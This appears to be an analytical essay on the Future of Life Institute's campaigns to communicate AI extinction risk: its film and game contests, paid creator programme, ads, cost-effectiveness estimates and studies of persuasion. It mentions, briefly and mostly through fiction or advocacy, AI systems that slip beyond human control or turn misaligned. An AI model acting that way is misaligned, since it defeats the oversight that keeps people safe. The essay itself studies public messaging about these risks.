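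The written reactions are warm. The blog post *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) was by a viewer who found the film while scrolling through YouTube, watched it through to the credits and recommended it to people of any background, because the only AI researcher in it "does not speak technical". Pluimers (2025) collected YouTube comments in *Writing Doom*, a post on a programming blog. One person praised the analogy of the five-year-old with a company, and another picked out the line "people don't want to change what they want". Someone who had worked on machine learning since long before the current boom was delighted to see familiar arguments made "with comedy and wit".

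One commenter wrote an extra scene to address Jerry's objection. In it, Max writes down a way to kill everyone and shows it only to Gail, who is horrified and agrees that it would work. The joke is good, but Jerry and the audience never learn what the plan is.

These comments suggest that people understood the film, and some repeated its analogies accurately. But Pluimers chose the comments he found interesting, and some came from people already familiar with the subject. At least two commenters studied or worked on machine learning, and another recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Pluimers thought the final lesson of *WarGames*, that "the only winning move is not to play", might also apply to superintelligence, but he doubted that anyone would build one in his lifetime. He may have accepted the film's argument without thinking it urgent, which would be a change in understanding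 or attitude but not in salience.

In *Seat at the Table*, a post about her next film on AI, Shepherd wrote that it is "always hard to gauge" what effect a film has, especially on people who know little about the subject. She asked readers to show the new film to such people and report back, and said that similar anecdotes about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful to her. Anecdotes can help a film-maker notice a confusing scene, but they are likely to come from supporters of the project.

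### A graphic novel and the judges' comments

*ZARA MARS*, one of the five $10,000 winners, is a graphic novel for older school pupils and college students. Marcus Eriksen wrote it, Alberto Hidalgo drew it and Vanessa Morrow designed the website. In 2052, Captain Zara is on a nine-month journey home from Mars. She talks through a mind link with Sarvajña, the ship's sentient superintelligence, about the risks and rewards of such machines, including what happens if their values differ from ours or if people misuse them.

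Both works consist mostly of conversation, but Shepherd's characters disagree and have a job to finish, so their explanations also move the story along. Captain Zara discusses superintelligence with a superintelligence, a neat idea that makes it easier for the story to turn into a lesson. Judge Sofia Pires was sometimes unsure which character was speaking in that story, and thought general readers would need more explanation of protein folding and the Turing test. By contrast, she praised *Writing Doom* for a "great flow" that led people through the characters' different perspectives.

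*ZARA MARS* comes with a discussion guide for teachers, an advantage over a YouTube film. A class that reads it will include pupils with no interest in AI, and the teacher can find out what they understood. It was probably the entry best suited to testing the second of the five steps from audience to policy, though FLI has not reported any such test.

The judges approved of humour, simple comparisons and signs of hope. Erkers liked the short story *Beyond Control* partly because it was "not all doomy". Their most common complaint was length. Eddy Altmann struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated introduction to existential risk, and he thought a winning interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would have worked better as a series of short videos. Erkers wanted a film of more than 34 minutes cut to between 7 and 12. That is reasonable advice for most online videos, although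 Shepherd's *Writing Doom* runs for more than twice the 12-minute maximum.

Justin Liang, the judge from Google, noticed two cases in which the message got in the way. He enjoyed a cartoon in which a superintelligence named after the footballer Lionel Messi endangers humanity, but said its soundtrack made it sound more like a commercial. He also liked playing *Ctrl+Cmd*, a game about running an AI company, but could not understand why nearly all technological progress in it seemed to make society worse off. Players who notice that the designers fixed the result may stop believing what the game teaches.

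FLI's page shows only excerpts of the judges' comments, so the judges may have made harsher criticisms in private. Most of the excerpts are about how clear, accurate or appealing an entry was. Some judges guessed how an audience would respond to an entry, but none reported testing one on an audience. FLI had suggested that entrants research their audience and test a prototype. When Shepherd came on FLI's podcast in November 2024, she and Gus Docker spent about eight minutes discussing getting feedback, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024).

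Dr Waku, the YouTuber who interviewed Bengio, said Bengio would probably not have taken part without the contest. FLI later joined the Long-Term Future Fund in paying for Shepherd's *Seat at the Table*, in which a girl visits her father's AI company and meets a system that the company's co-founder thinks is too dangerous to release.

### Aguirre's essay

FLI's next contest was about a single piece of writing, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Aguirre defined AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argued that many present systems are strong in one or two of these, but a machine that matched the best people in all three could replace them entirely, then improve itself until nobody could control it. Even if researchers solved the alignment problem, AGI could concentrate power in a few companies or provoke a war between countries that feared falling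 behind. He therefore wanted governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence by tracking the computing power used for AI, capping it, making developers of the most dangerous systems pay for any harm even if they had not been careless, and requiring more proof of safety for more dangerous systems. Companies could still build what he called Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level.

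The caps would apply to running AI systems as well as training them. This partly addresses the problem of reasoning models, which Docker had raised with Aguirre on FLI's podcast. Aguirre thought the caps were enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. In "The choice before us", the last chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he wrote that humanity could still go further later, after a global dialogue and with strong guarantees of safety.

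Aguirre thought the main thing missing was "political and social will", which he expected to come from a widespread realisation of what AI companies were doing. A contest could help spread that realisation. FLI estimates that the essay takes two or three hours to read, so very few voters will finish it, but many more might watch a cartoon based on it.

### The Keep The Future Human contest

FLI announced the contest on 3 September 2025 and set a deadline of 30 November. Entrants had to make a piece of digital media that explored or illustrated the essay's "key messages" and took no more than 20 minutes to enjoy. According to the *Creative Contest* page on the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, the aims included spreading the ideas to more people, starting public discussion and motivating action "in the real world". Suggested projects included a comic-book version of the essay, an infographic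 of its appendixes and a platform for a new political party.

Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged the entries. They offered five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. Winners also received a paperback of the essay and a branded hoodie, T-shirt or cap. Anyone who persuaded someone else to submit a sincere entry got a $30 Amazon voucher.

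FLI paid much more attention to distribution than it had in 2024. It encouraged entrants to say exactly whom they wanted to reach and through which channel, and warned that a broad audience is much harder to reach than a specific one. It also offered grants of $500 or more to promote winning entries with a strong plan. Winners had to publish their work within the 48 hours before FLI announced the results, presumably so that the entries would all appear at about the same time.

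The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received more than 300 entries and eventually gave nine special prizes instead of five. If each special prize was worth the advertised $2,500, FLI would have paid $122,500 in total. FLI was offering more prizes and paying for referrals, so the larger number of entries doesn't show that more artists had become interested in superintelligence. It also promoted the contest alongside its campaign against superintelligence. FLI's *Newsletter archive* shows that the 1 November 2025 issue carried a final call for entries under a headline about more than 65,000 signatures for a ban.

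Three of the five grand prizes went to games:

- ***The AI After Tomorrow***, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a board game in which two players work together to find four "Solutions" before an AGI becomes uncontrollable.
- ***The Alignment Game***, by Radina Kraeva, gives the player seven decisions as an "AI Policy Czar", on subjects such as compute limits and liability, and has six possible endings.
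- ***The Choice Before Us***, by Nick Shapiro, puts the player in charge of an AI start-up.
- ***Will AI Destroy Humanity?***, by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, is a 3D animation that covers four measures to prevent uncontrolled AGI and suggests what viewers can do.
- ***The Button***, by Vaibhav Jain, is a short story about a safety researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that the company will win the race.

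At least three of these seem to convey Aguirre's proposals quite directly. Jain's story is the exception, since FLI's description of it mentions no policy.

Shapiro explained his choices in *A browser game about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If players build too slowly, a rival company takes their resources, and if they build too fast without working on alignment, everybody loses. Later they can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. Players win by building tools that help people, much as Aguirre recommends. As their AI grows more powerful, the game's controls start to misbehave. Shapiro wanted a misaligned AI to feel "real and a little unsettling".

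Shapiro hoped that people would share the game with friends and family who had heard of alignment but didn't see why it mattered. A game may well be better than an essay at showing why companies race when none of them wants to, because the player feels the same pressure. But Shapiro decided that the framework in the game would usually catch cheaters, and whether it would do so in real life is one of the hardest questions about Aguirre's plan. He said that the game was not a simulation and that he had made trade-offs to make it fun.

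The first replies came from LessWrong readers, who were mostly familiar with alignment already. One enjoyed realising that the upgrades stood for the A, the G and the I of AGI. Another, who had played for only about a minute, expected to be somewhat confused at first.

FLI doesn't appear to have published figures for how many people saw or played the winning entries, and its newsletter announcement gave none. This is surprising given the emphasis on distribution. View counts alone would not have been enough, because FLI wanted the entries to motivate action. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly calls minutes of viewing the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act.

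### Three briefs compared

FLI left less for artists to decide with each contest.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Imagine a good world with AGI | Explain superintelligence and its dangers | Spread the ideas of Aguirre's essay |
| AGI or superintelligence is | part of a good future | a threat to explain | something not to build |
| The solution | Entrants invent one | Optional | Aguirre's proposals |
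| Entries | 144 teams | More than 180 | More than 300 |

In the 2022 contest, FLI fixed the setting and required AGI to exist, but entrants had to work out for themselves how the world had stayed safe, and they gave very different answers. In 2024 FLI chose a danger as the subject and left the remedy open, and in 2025 it specified both the danger and the remedy.

The criteria also changed. Scientific accuracy had been one of the three in 2024, so an entry could lose marks for an implausible scenario. In 2025 FLI judged engagement with the essay instead, so an entry could presumably do well by repeating Aguirre's claims faithfully, whether or not they were right. FLI also made creative execution a criterion for the first time since its contests had turned to warnings.

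In 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) complained that depictions of the future in the media were "overwhelmingly dystopian", but its next contest asked for more stories about disaster. FLI could defend this choice by arguing that the usual film about killer robots makes people fear the wrong thing. *Writing Doom* supports that argument, because its characters spend most of their time explaining why superintelligence would not behave like a film villain. In 2025, FLI also suggested a hopeful story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish, which would nearly have fitted the 2022 contest.

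### A clear message or a freer artist

The history of *The Day After* is a good argument for FLI's approach in 2025. The film offered no way to prevent a nuclear war, and both sides of the freeze debate kept their views, whereas *WarGames* left President Reagan with a question that his officials could answer. Campaigners who want limits on computing power should probably say so. FLI was also open about its purpose, so entrants could not have mistaken the contest for a neutral arts prize.

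The usual objection to art made to order is that it is worse and that audiences trust it less. Shepherd's experience with *Seat at the Table* supports the first claim. Her early drafts concentrated more on the risks, and she got into "a real tangle with the writing". She resolved it by remembering that she had taken up the subject because it was interesting, and by giving the film a sense of wonder, which she thought made it much better. Nobody had required her to focus on the risks, so the problem may come from starting with a lesson, even one the artist chooses.

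Shepherd has also come to think that stories about AI, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". FLI had said much the same in 2022 and recommended hopeful visions as a remedy, but Shepherd says those have almost no effect on her. She plans to try "making prevention sexy" instead, which is closer to the last scene of *Writing Doom* than to anything in the worldbuilding contest.

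*Writing Doom* also shows that a set subject can produce good work. Shepherd had to explain a danger that FLI had defined in advance, and she made a funny film about people who disagree. It may have helped that she could choose her own ending and let Jerry ask awkward questions. Under the 2025 rules, she would have had to include Aguirre's ideas and keep the film under 20 minutes, and Aguirre would have been one of the judges. The two briefs can't be compared fairly without viewing figures for the 2025 winners. *Writing Doom* was also the best of more than 180 entries and had a year longer to find an audience, so its success may not be due to the looser brief.

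The worry about trust is harder to settle with these examples. On YouTube, the title of Shepherd's film includes the words "Award-Winning Short Film", and a viewer may not realise that the $20,000 award came from an organisation campaigning on the film's subject. Some viewers would feel misled if they found out, while others would think it natural for a safety group to reward a film about safety. FLI could test this by showing the film to two groups of strangers, telling only one group who gave the prize, and asking both how much of the film they believed.

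## Paid video creators and advertising since 2025

Artists take most of the risk in a contest. Suzy Shepherd had to finish *Writing Doom* before she knew whether FLI would give her anything, and more than 170 of the other entries in 2024 earned nothing. Since 2025 FLI has also offered to pay creators before they make their work, through its Digital Media Accelerator. In 2026 it started a national advertising campaign. Both the accelerator and the campaign have much bigger budgets than the contests had.

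Paying in advance suits professional video creators, since few of them can spend weeks on a contest entry that will probably lose. They also bring an audience. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, got far more views by paying other creators than from its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

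FLI had worked with outside video-makers before. In the summer of 2024 it helped its partner Pindex produce a video in which the actor Stephen Fry described the risks of ever more powerful AI, according to the *New $4 million grants program!* issue of FLI's newsletter. FLI also makes larger grants to organisations. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records $250,000 for a project to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. The accelerator is different because any creator can apply. FLI continued to run contests alongside it, including the Keep the Future Human contest the same year.

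### What the accelerator pays for

FLI wants creators with an existing following or a strong idea for reaching people new to the subject. It is "especially eager" to fund those who will keep talking about AI safety in their regular output, according to its *Digital Media Accelerator*. A contest cannot ensure this, because winners have no obligation to mention the subject again.

FLI's examples include a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about safety research and a podcast for general listeners. An education account could also make a short series about AGI and jobs, and a channel that covers new gadgets could say more about AI risk. The last two seem the most promising because their viewers came for something else, which makes those viewers the closest online equivalent to the people who watched *The Day After* because it was on.

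In September 2026 FLI said it was prioritizing three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and how people might lose control of it. It also warned applicants that reviews were taking longer than usual.

Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that FLI had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The accelerator's application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, nearly as much as the whole 2025 contest paid in prizes. If FLI had spent that much every month for a year, the average project would have received about $40,000, but the real average could be quite different because FLI may have spent less than it planned.

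FLI does not list the recipients on the accelerator's page, so it is hard to follow up on them. The YouTube channel Siliconversations has received FLI money, though not necessarily through the accelerator. Its videos about AI safety had about two million views by September 2025. In May of that year it published "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", made with ControlAI. The trick was to email an elected representative using a tool on ControlAI's website. The video had at most 80,000 views when the count of emails passed 2,000, so roughly one view in 40 led to an email. That is a high rate for an online video, and it is rare for anyone to count what viewers do after watching.

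The Future of Life Institute also features six videos from March to June 2026 that it made itself or with other creators. They include Shepherd's second film on AI, "Why the job market is collapsing" and two about why curing cancer is hard. FLI does not say which of the six it made alone.

### Protect What's Human

FLI announced its advertising campaign on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that FLI could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That maximum is more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all media and outreach in 2025, excluding staff pay. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a news site in the state.

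One of the ads, "Hands", praises the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care". It says people have always had tools, but a machine feels no pride in its work and cannot raise a child to be good. It concludes that the hands that built America must build what comes next. The launch announcement also quoted Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

Neither the announcement nor the passages of the ad that FLI released mention extinction. The campaign focuses on work, children and family life, much like the podcast's recent episodes. This is sensible advertising, since the Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranks low among the public's worries about AI. But a viewer could agree with everything in "Hands" and still think superintelligence is science fiction.

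Anthony Aguirre said the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human", but Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, reported its launch for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National under a headline about an "advertising blitz against AI".

Hardin wrote that large majorities in all five states already strongly supported regulating AI. If so, few people needed persuading, and the purpose of the ads was to make people care more about a view they already held and to make politicians notice it. These aims correspond to salience and action in the five steps from audience to policy. On the campaign's website, *Protect what's human*, the Future of Life Institute asks visitors to sign up for alerts, tell family and friends, and watch a video.

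FLI does not appear to have published any measure of the campaign's effect, such as a poll or the number of people who signed up. Because the campaign started in only five states, FLI could have asked people there and in similar states without the ads to name the country's biggest problems, before the campaign and again a few months later. Comparing the change in how often each group mentioned AI would have given decent evidence of whether the ads made the issue more salient, though local arguments over data centres might have confused the result.

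### Who pays and who decides

In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that this kind of spending had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few rich people fund a large part of the movement, including FLI. But this doesn't support Sacks's conclusion, because 30 video projects are far too few to have turned a country against an industry. If FLI's videos are too minor to manufacture distrust, though, they may also be too minor to achieve what FLI wants.

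Cumming has stressed how varied the movement's allies are, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". Such people are unlikely to have taken their views from one funder, but that does not help viewers find out who paid for a video.

FLI requires everyone it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which leaves the wording and placement to the creator. A sentence spoken at the start of a video and a line at the bottom of a description that few people open might both count as appropriate. Nobody seems to have checked how recipients interpret the rule.

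On TikTok the rule may be hard to follow. TikTok bans paid political advertising, including political posts that creators are paid to make. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on influencers who had taken money from a political campaign. One of them, Sander Jennings, had received $22,000 and said that he and the campaign had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments, to get around TikTok's practice of removing paid political posts. In seven other cases the disclosure was in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive. FLI was not involved, but a creator who takes FLI's money and calls for a law against superintelligence might also have to choose between labelling the post clearly and keeping it up.

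FLI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the names and amounts, as it did for the AI Narrative Project. Journalists and viewers could then look up a channel.

FLI's description of the accelerator does not mention editorial control, so it is unclear whether FLI sees scripts before publication or can ask for changes. It may not need to, because a funder that chooses its creators and announces its preferred topics can expect videos it likes, and a creator who hopes for a second grant has a reason to please it.

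Another programme, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, sets the clearest condition on content. It supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society, though the rule doesn't specify what opinion they express. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about work and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in Africa or the African diaspora. She thinks they might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety.

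Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode with ControlAI, is the best example of a creator who kept his own opinion. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also said he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". But people who saw only the sponsored episode would not have learned that he had doubts.

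### What the industry pays

AI companies pay creators far more, mostly to advertise products. *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the two companies were giving some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months. One such deal would use up four to six months of the accelerator's planned budget. Forgash (2025) reported that Microsoft had recruited some of America's most popular influencers because its Copilot assistants had 150 million monthly users, while OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT.

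These payments can annoy an audience even when the sponsor is obvious. OpenAI invited influencers to a summer-camp-themed trip in New York's Hudson Valley to try a new work tool. Followers and other creators accused them of selling out, according to SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. Some creators have refused AI companies' money. Disclosing a sponsorship can therefore draw criticism of a creator, which helps to explain why people hide sponsorships.

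Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, offers a closer comparison than a chatbot advertisement because it covers a campaign about the law. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. Model Republic found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some defended selling Nvidia's chips to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one disclosure named Build American AI, a group with links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

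Model Republic had no invoices and relied on the links in the posts. Many passed through a tracking address before reaching the article, and some ended with a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. Urban Legend declined to comment. The technical evidence of its involvement is good, and one influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links openly invited others to join the company. The clients' identities are less clear. Of at least two dozen AI campaigns, three promoted articles that took a cautious or pro-safety line, so the company may also have worked for clients on that side.

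FLI's published rule is better than this practice, but it doesn't show whether FLI's creators follow it. Model Republic examined what the influencers actually posted, so a fair comparison would require the same review of posts from FLI's 30 projects.

### Minutes watched per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen made the most detailed public estimate of what such videos are worth in September 2025. Chen works at Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, including some videos on AI safety. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, set out to copy GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. His unit was the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

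Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

He then divided the total by what the videos had cost, including the value of the makers' unpaid time and subtracting any income from advertising or sponsors. The three Q factors are judgements:

- **Qa, the audience**, is 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
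- **Qf, fidelity**, reflects how well the video gets its message across and how important that message is. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. If ten minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, it scores 0.1.
- **Qm, alignment of the message**, runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants people to hear.

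For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's videos for 31.6 million minutes, assuming that they saw a third of each one. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. That gives about 32 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. Miles's audience scored 12 because several people had said they worked in AI safety partly thanks to him, and his fidelity is 1 by definition. His message also received the maximum score, so the result is about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

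Abramovitch estimated that good AI safety channels achieved 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar spent on promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight unadjusted minutes, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy ten. These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage, since most of them leave out the quality factors. Miles gets four times as many unadjusted minutes per dollar as advertising does, and the rest of the gap comes from his audience's score of 12.

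The inputs are also uncertain. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 and that his channel had 46 million minutes of viewing. Those figures would raise his score to more than 1,800, though Abramovitch's higher cost figure was meant to include unpaid work. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, calculated a score of 389 for them, compared with Abramovitch's 18. He attributed the difference to an error in the minutes watched and also disputed the costs. A ranking that can change this much when a creator disputes the inputs should not decide who gets a grant, and Abramovitch himself did not think it should cause large shifts in funding.

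### FLI in the estimate

The list did include FLI's podcast, with 17 million views and a cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that 17 million was the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, whose budgets the $500,000 probably did not cover. He counted roughly one million views on the podcast's own playlist. The estimate had therefore included FLI's films by accident and greatly overstated the podcast's views.

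A rough correction starts from the show's average episode length, about 69 minutes. If viewers watched a third of each episode, a million views would come to 23 million minutes, or 46 per dollar if the show cost $500,000. Trazzi thought a third was too generous for podcasts, because people watched only 12% of his own most popular ones. At that rate the figure falls to about 17. This is still at least twice what advertising buys, without counting people who listen on audio apps or giving extra weight to a well-informed audience. But the $500,000 was a guess, and FLI has not published the actual cost.

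*Writing Doom* does far better. It is 27 minutes long and has 1.2 million views, so assuming again that people watch a third, it has been watched for almost 11 million minutes. That is 540 minutes per dollar of its $20,000 prize, or about 150 per dollar of the $70,000 that FLI gave to all the winners. The second figure is a fairer comparison with other ways of spending money, since FLI could not have known in advance which entry would succeed. Neither figure includes Shepherd's unpaid time, which Abramovitch would have counted.

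By the same rough arithmetic, the $8 million for Protect What's Human could buy 64 million minutes at eight minutes per dollar. That is about two minutes of advertising for each of the roughly 30 million people in the five states.

### What a minute leaves out

In unweighted minutes, two minutes of "Hands" count the same as two minutes of an interview about compute caps. Any further distinction is up to the evaluator and depends largely on what the evaluator wants. Abramovitch gave the example of someone who most wants viewers to take up a career in AI safety and values a call to pause AI half as much. That person would halve the score of FLI's campaign videos, while FLI would presumably reverse the weights.

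The formula also gives every minute equal value, though the first minute may matter much more than the hundredth for someone who has never heard of the problem. Many viewers subscribe to several of these channels, so a good part of the total probably comes from the same enthusiasts. The formula doesn't subtract anything for viewers who lose trust in a creator after finding out who paid.

Above all, minutes watched don't measure whether viewers changed their minds, which requires a different kind of evidence. If President Reagan's attention counted for a billion points, his private viewing of *The Day After* would score about the same as his viewing of *WarGames*, though only *WarGames* set officials to work. The scores would have shown this difference only if the evaluator had already guessed it and adjusted the fidelity factor.

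Counting the actions viewers take would help. Rational Animations, a much larger channel than Siliconversations, also made a video with ControlAI. It had about 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails than the 17-second trick, which was designed solely to get people to write. The Rational Animations video would almost certainly have ranked higher on viewing time.

FLI could collect such figures cheaply by giving each creator a separate link to its page of suggested actions. Urban Legend does something similar for its clients. FLI should probably not copy Urban Legend's payment per click, because that rewards creators for the titles that frighten the most people into clicking. It could instead publish how many people followed each link and what they did on the page.

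## Whether messages and stories about AI risk change opinion

No independent study appears to have measured whether FLI's award, podcast or contests changed anyone's opinion, and FLI doesn't seem to have published its own. More broadly, Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that pollsters have asked experts and the public about AI risk, but few people have tested how those views change after an audience hears the arguments.

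The closest evidence comes from experiments with stories about other subjects and from a few experiments in which people read or heard about the dangers of AI. National polls can't show what changed people's opinions.

### Stories about other subjects

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by a story rather than a stated argument. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants, who watched or listened to films, television series and radio dramas, most often about health or prejudice. The average effect was almost the same whether the producers had set out to persuade or, like the makers of *The Hunger Games*, had mainly wanted to entertain. This is mildly encouraging for FLI's contests.

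Attitudes moved 0.28 standard deviations towards the story's message, compared with those of people who saw nothing or something unrelated. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary. This shift would take someone from the middle of the unexposed group to above about 61% of it. Beliefs moved by 0.32 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.21.

These averages probably overstate the effect of a film on YouTube. Laboratory experiments produced an average effect of 0.32, but experiments in everyday settings produced only 0.11, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. People at home can stop watching after 20 seconds, whereas those in a laboratory watch because a researcher has asked them to.

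Earlier reviews found different effect sizes. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations of 0.17 between stories and beliefs and 0.19 between stories and attitudes, or very roughly 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies, reports a correlation of only 0.063. In that review, audio and video had a significant effect but print did not, so a short story may be a weaker choice than a film.

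The effects seem to fade, though not at once. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when researchers questioned people immediately and 0.20 when they waited more than a day. Those figures come from different experiments, so the gap doesn't reliably show how fast the effects fade. Researchers who went back to the same people nearly always found that the effect had shrunk, but sometimes part of it lasted more than a year.

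Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is, matters a great deal for FLI, but only four of the experiments measured it. Their average effect was 0.16, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.46, so stories might raise salience considerably or not at all.

It is also unclear whether stories persuade better than plain explanations. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in 14 comparisons between stories and other messages with the same content. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract larger audiences. That fits FLI's experience fairly well. An hour of Gus Docker's podcast might persuade a viewer of *Writing Doom* as much as the film did, but most of the film's viewers would never start the podcast.

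### Extinction and present harms

Some critics think messages about extinction do damage even when they persuade people. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disagrees with them.

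Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service, said in November 2025 that nobody needs a machine that kills everyone in ten years to see that "AI is already killing us today". She cited lost jobs, spying on citizens, false information and power in too few hands, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Other critics add that talk of future catastrophe benefits technology companies because it draws attention away from harms their products already cause.

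Hoes and Gilardi tested this criticism in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 participants in Britain. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential threats, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

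Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

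This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, in which a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other problems. Hoes's summary was a little more careful than the paper's title. According to the University of Zurich, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

But readers can rate both kinds of danger highly, while a legislature with room for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the human-like language people use about AI, lists agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi left open. Their participants also read only five short items, while a newspaper reader might see such headlines every week for years.

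*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Attention to present harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has risen too. That counts against the argument, though attention to present harms might have risen faster without the competition.

The two camps have since found some common ground. In 2026 Whittaker, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles cover children, jobs and corporate liability as well as superintelligence. FLI's advertisements now focus on work and family life, so the accusation of distraction fits its current campaign less well than it did the 2024 contest.

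### Newcomers and experts

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard spent about an hour with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, much longer than it took Hoes and Gilardi's readers to read a few lines of text. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

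Kestin and Soares asked people twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from wide bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median crossed from one to the next.

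The shift depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups are small, and the last row depends on two people. Still, the pattern is discouraging for the FLI podcast, whose listeners probably resemble the groups in the lower half of the table. It is more encouraging for a sponsored video on a general science channel.

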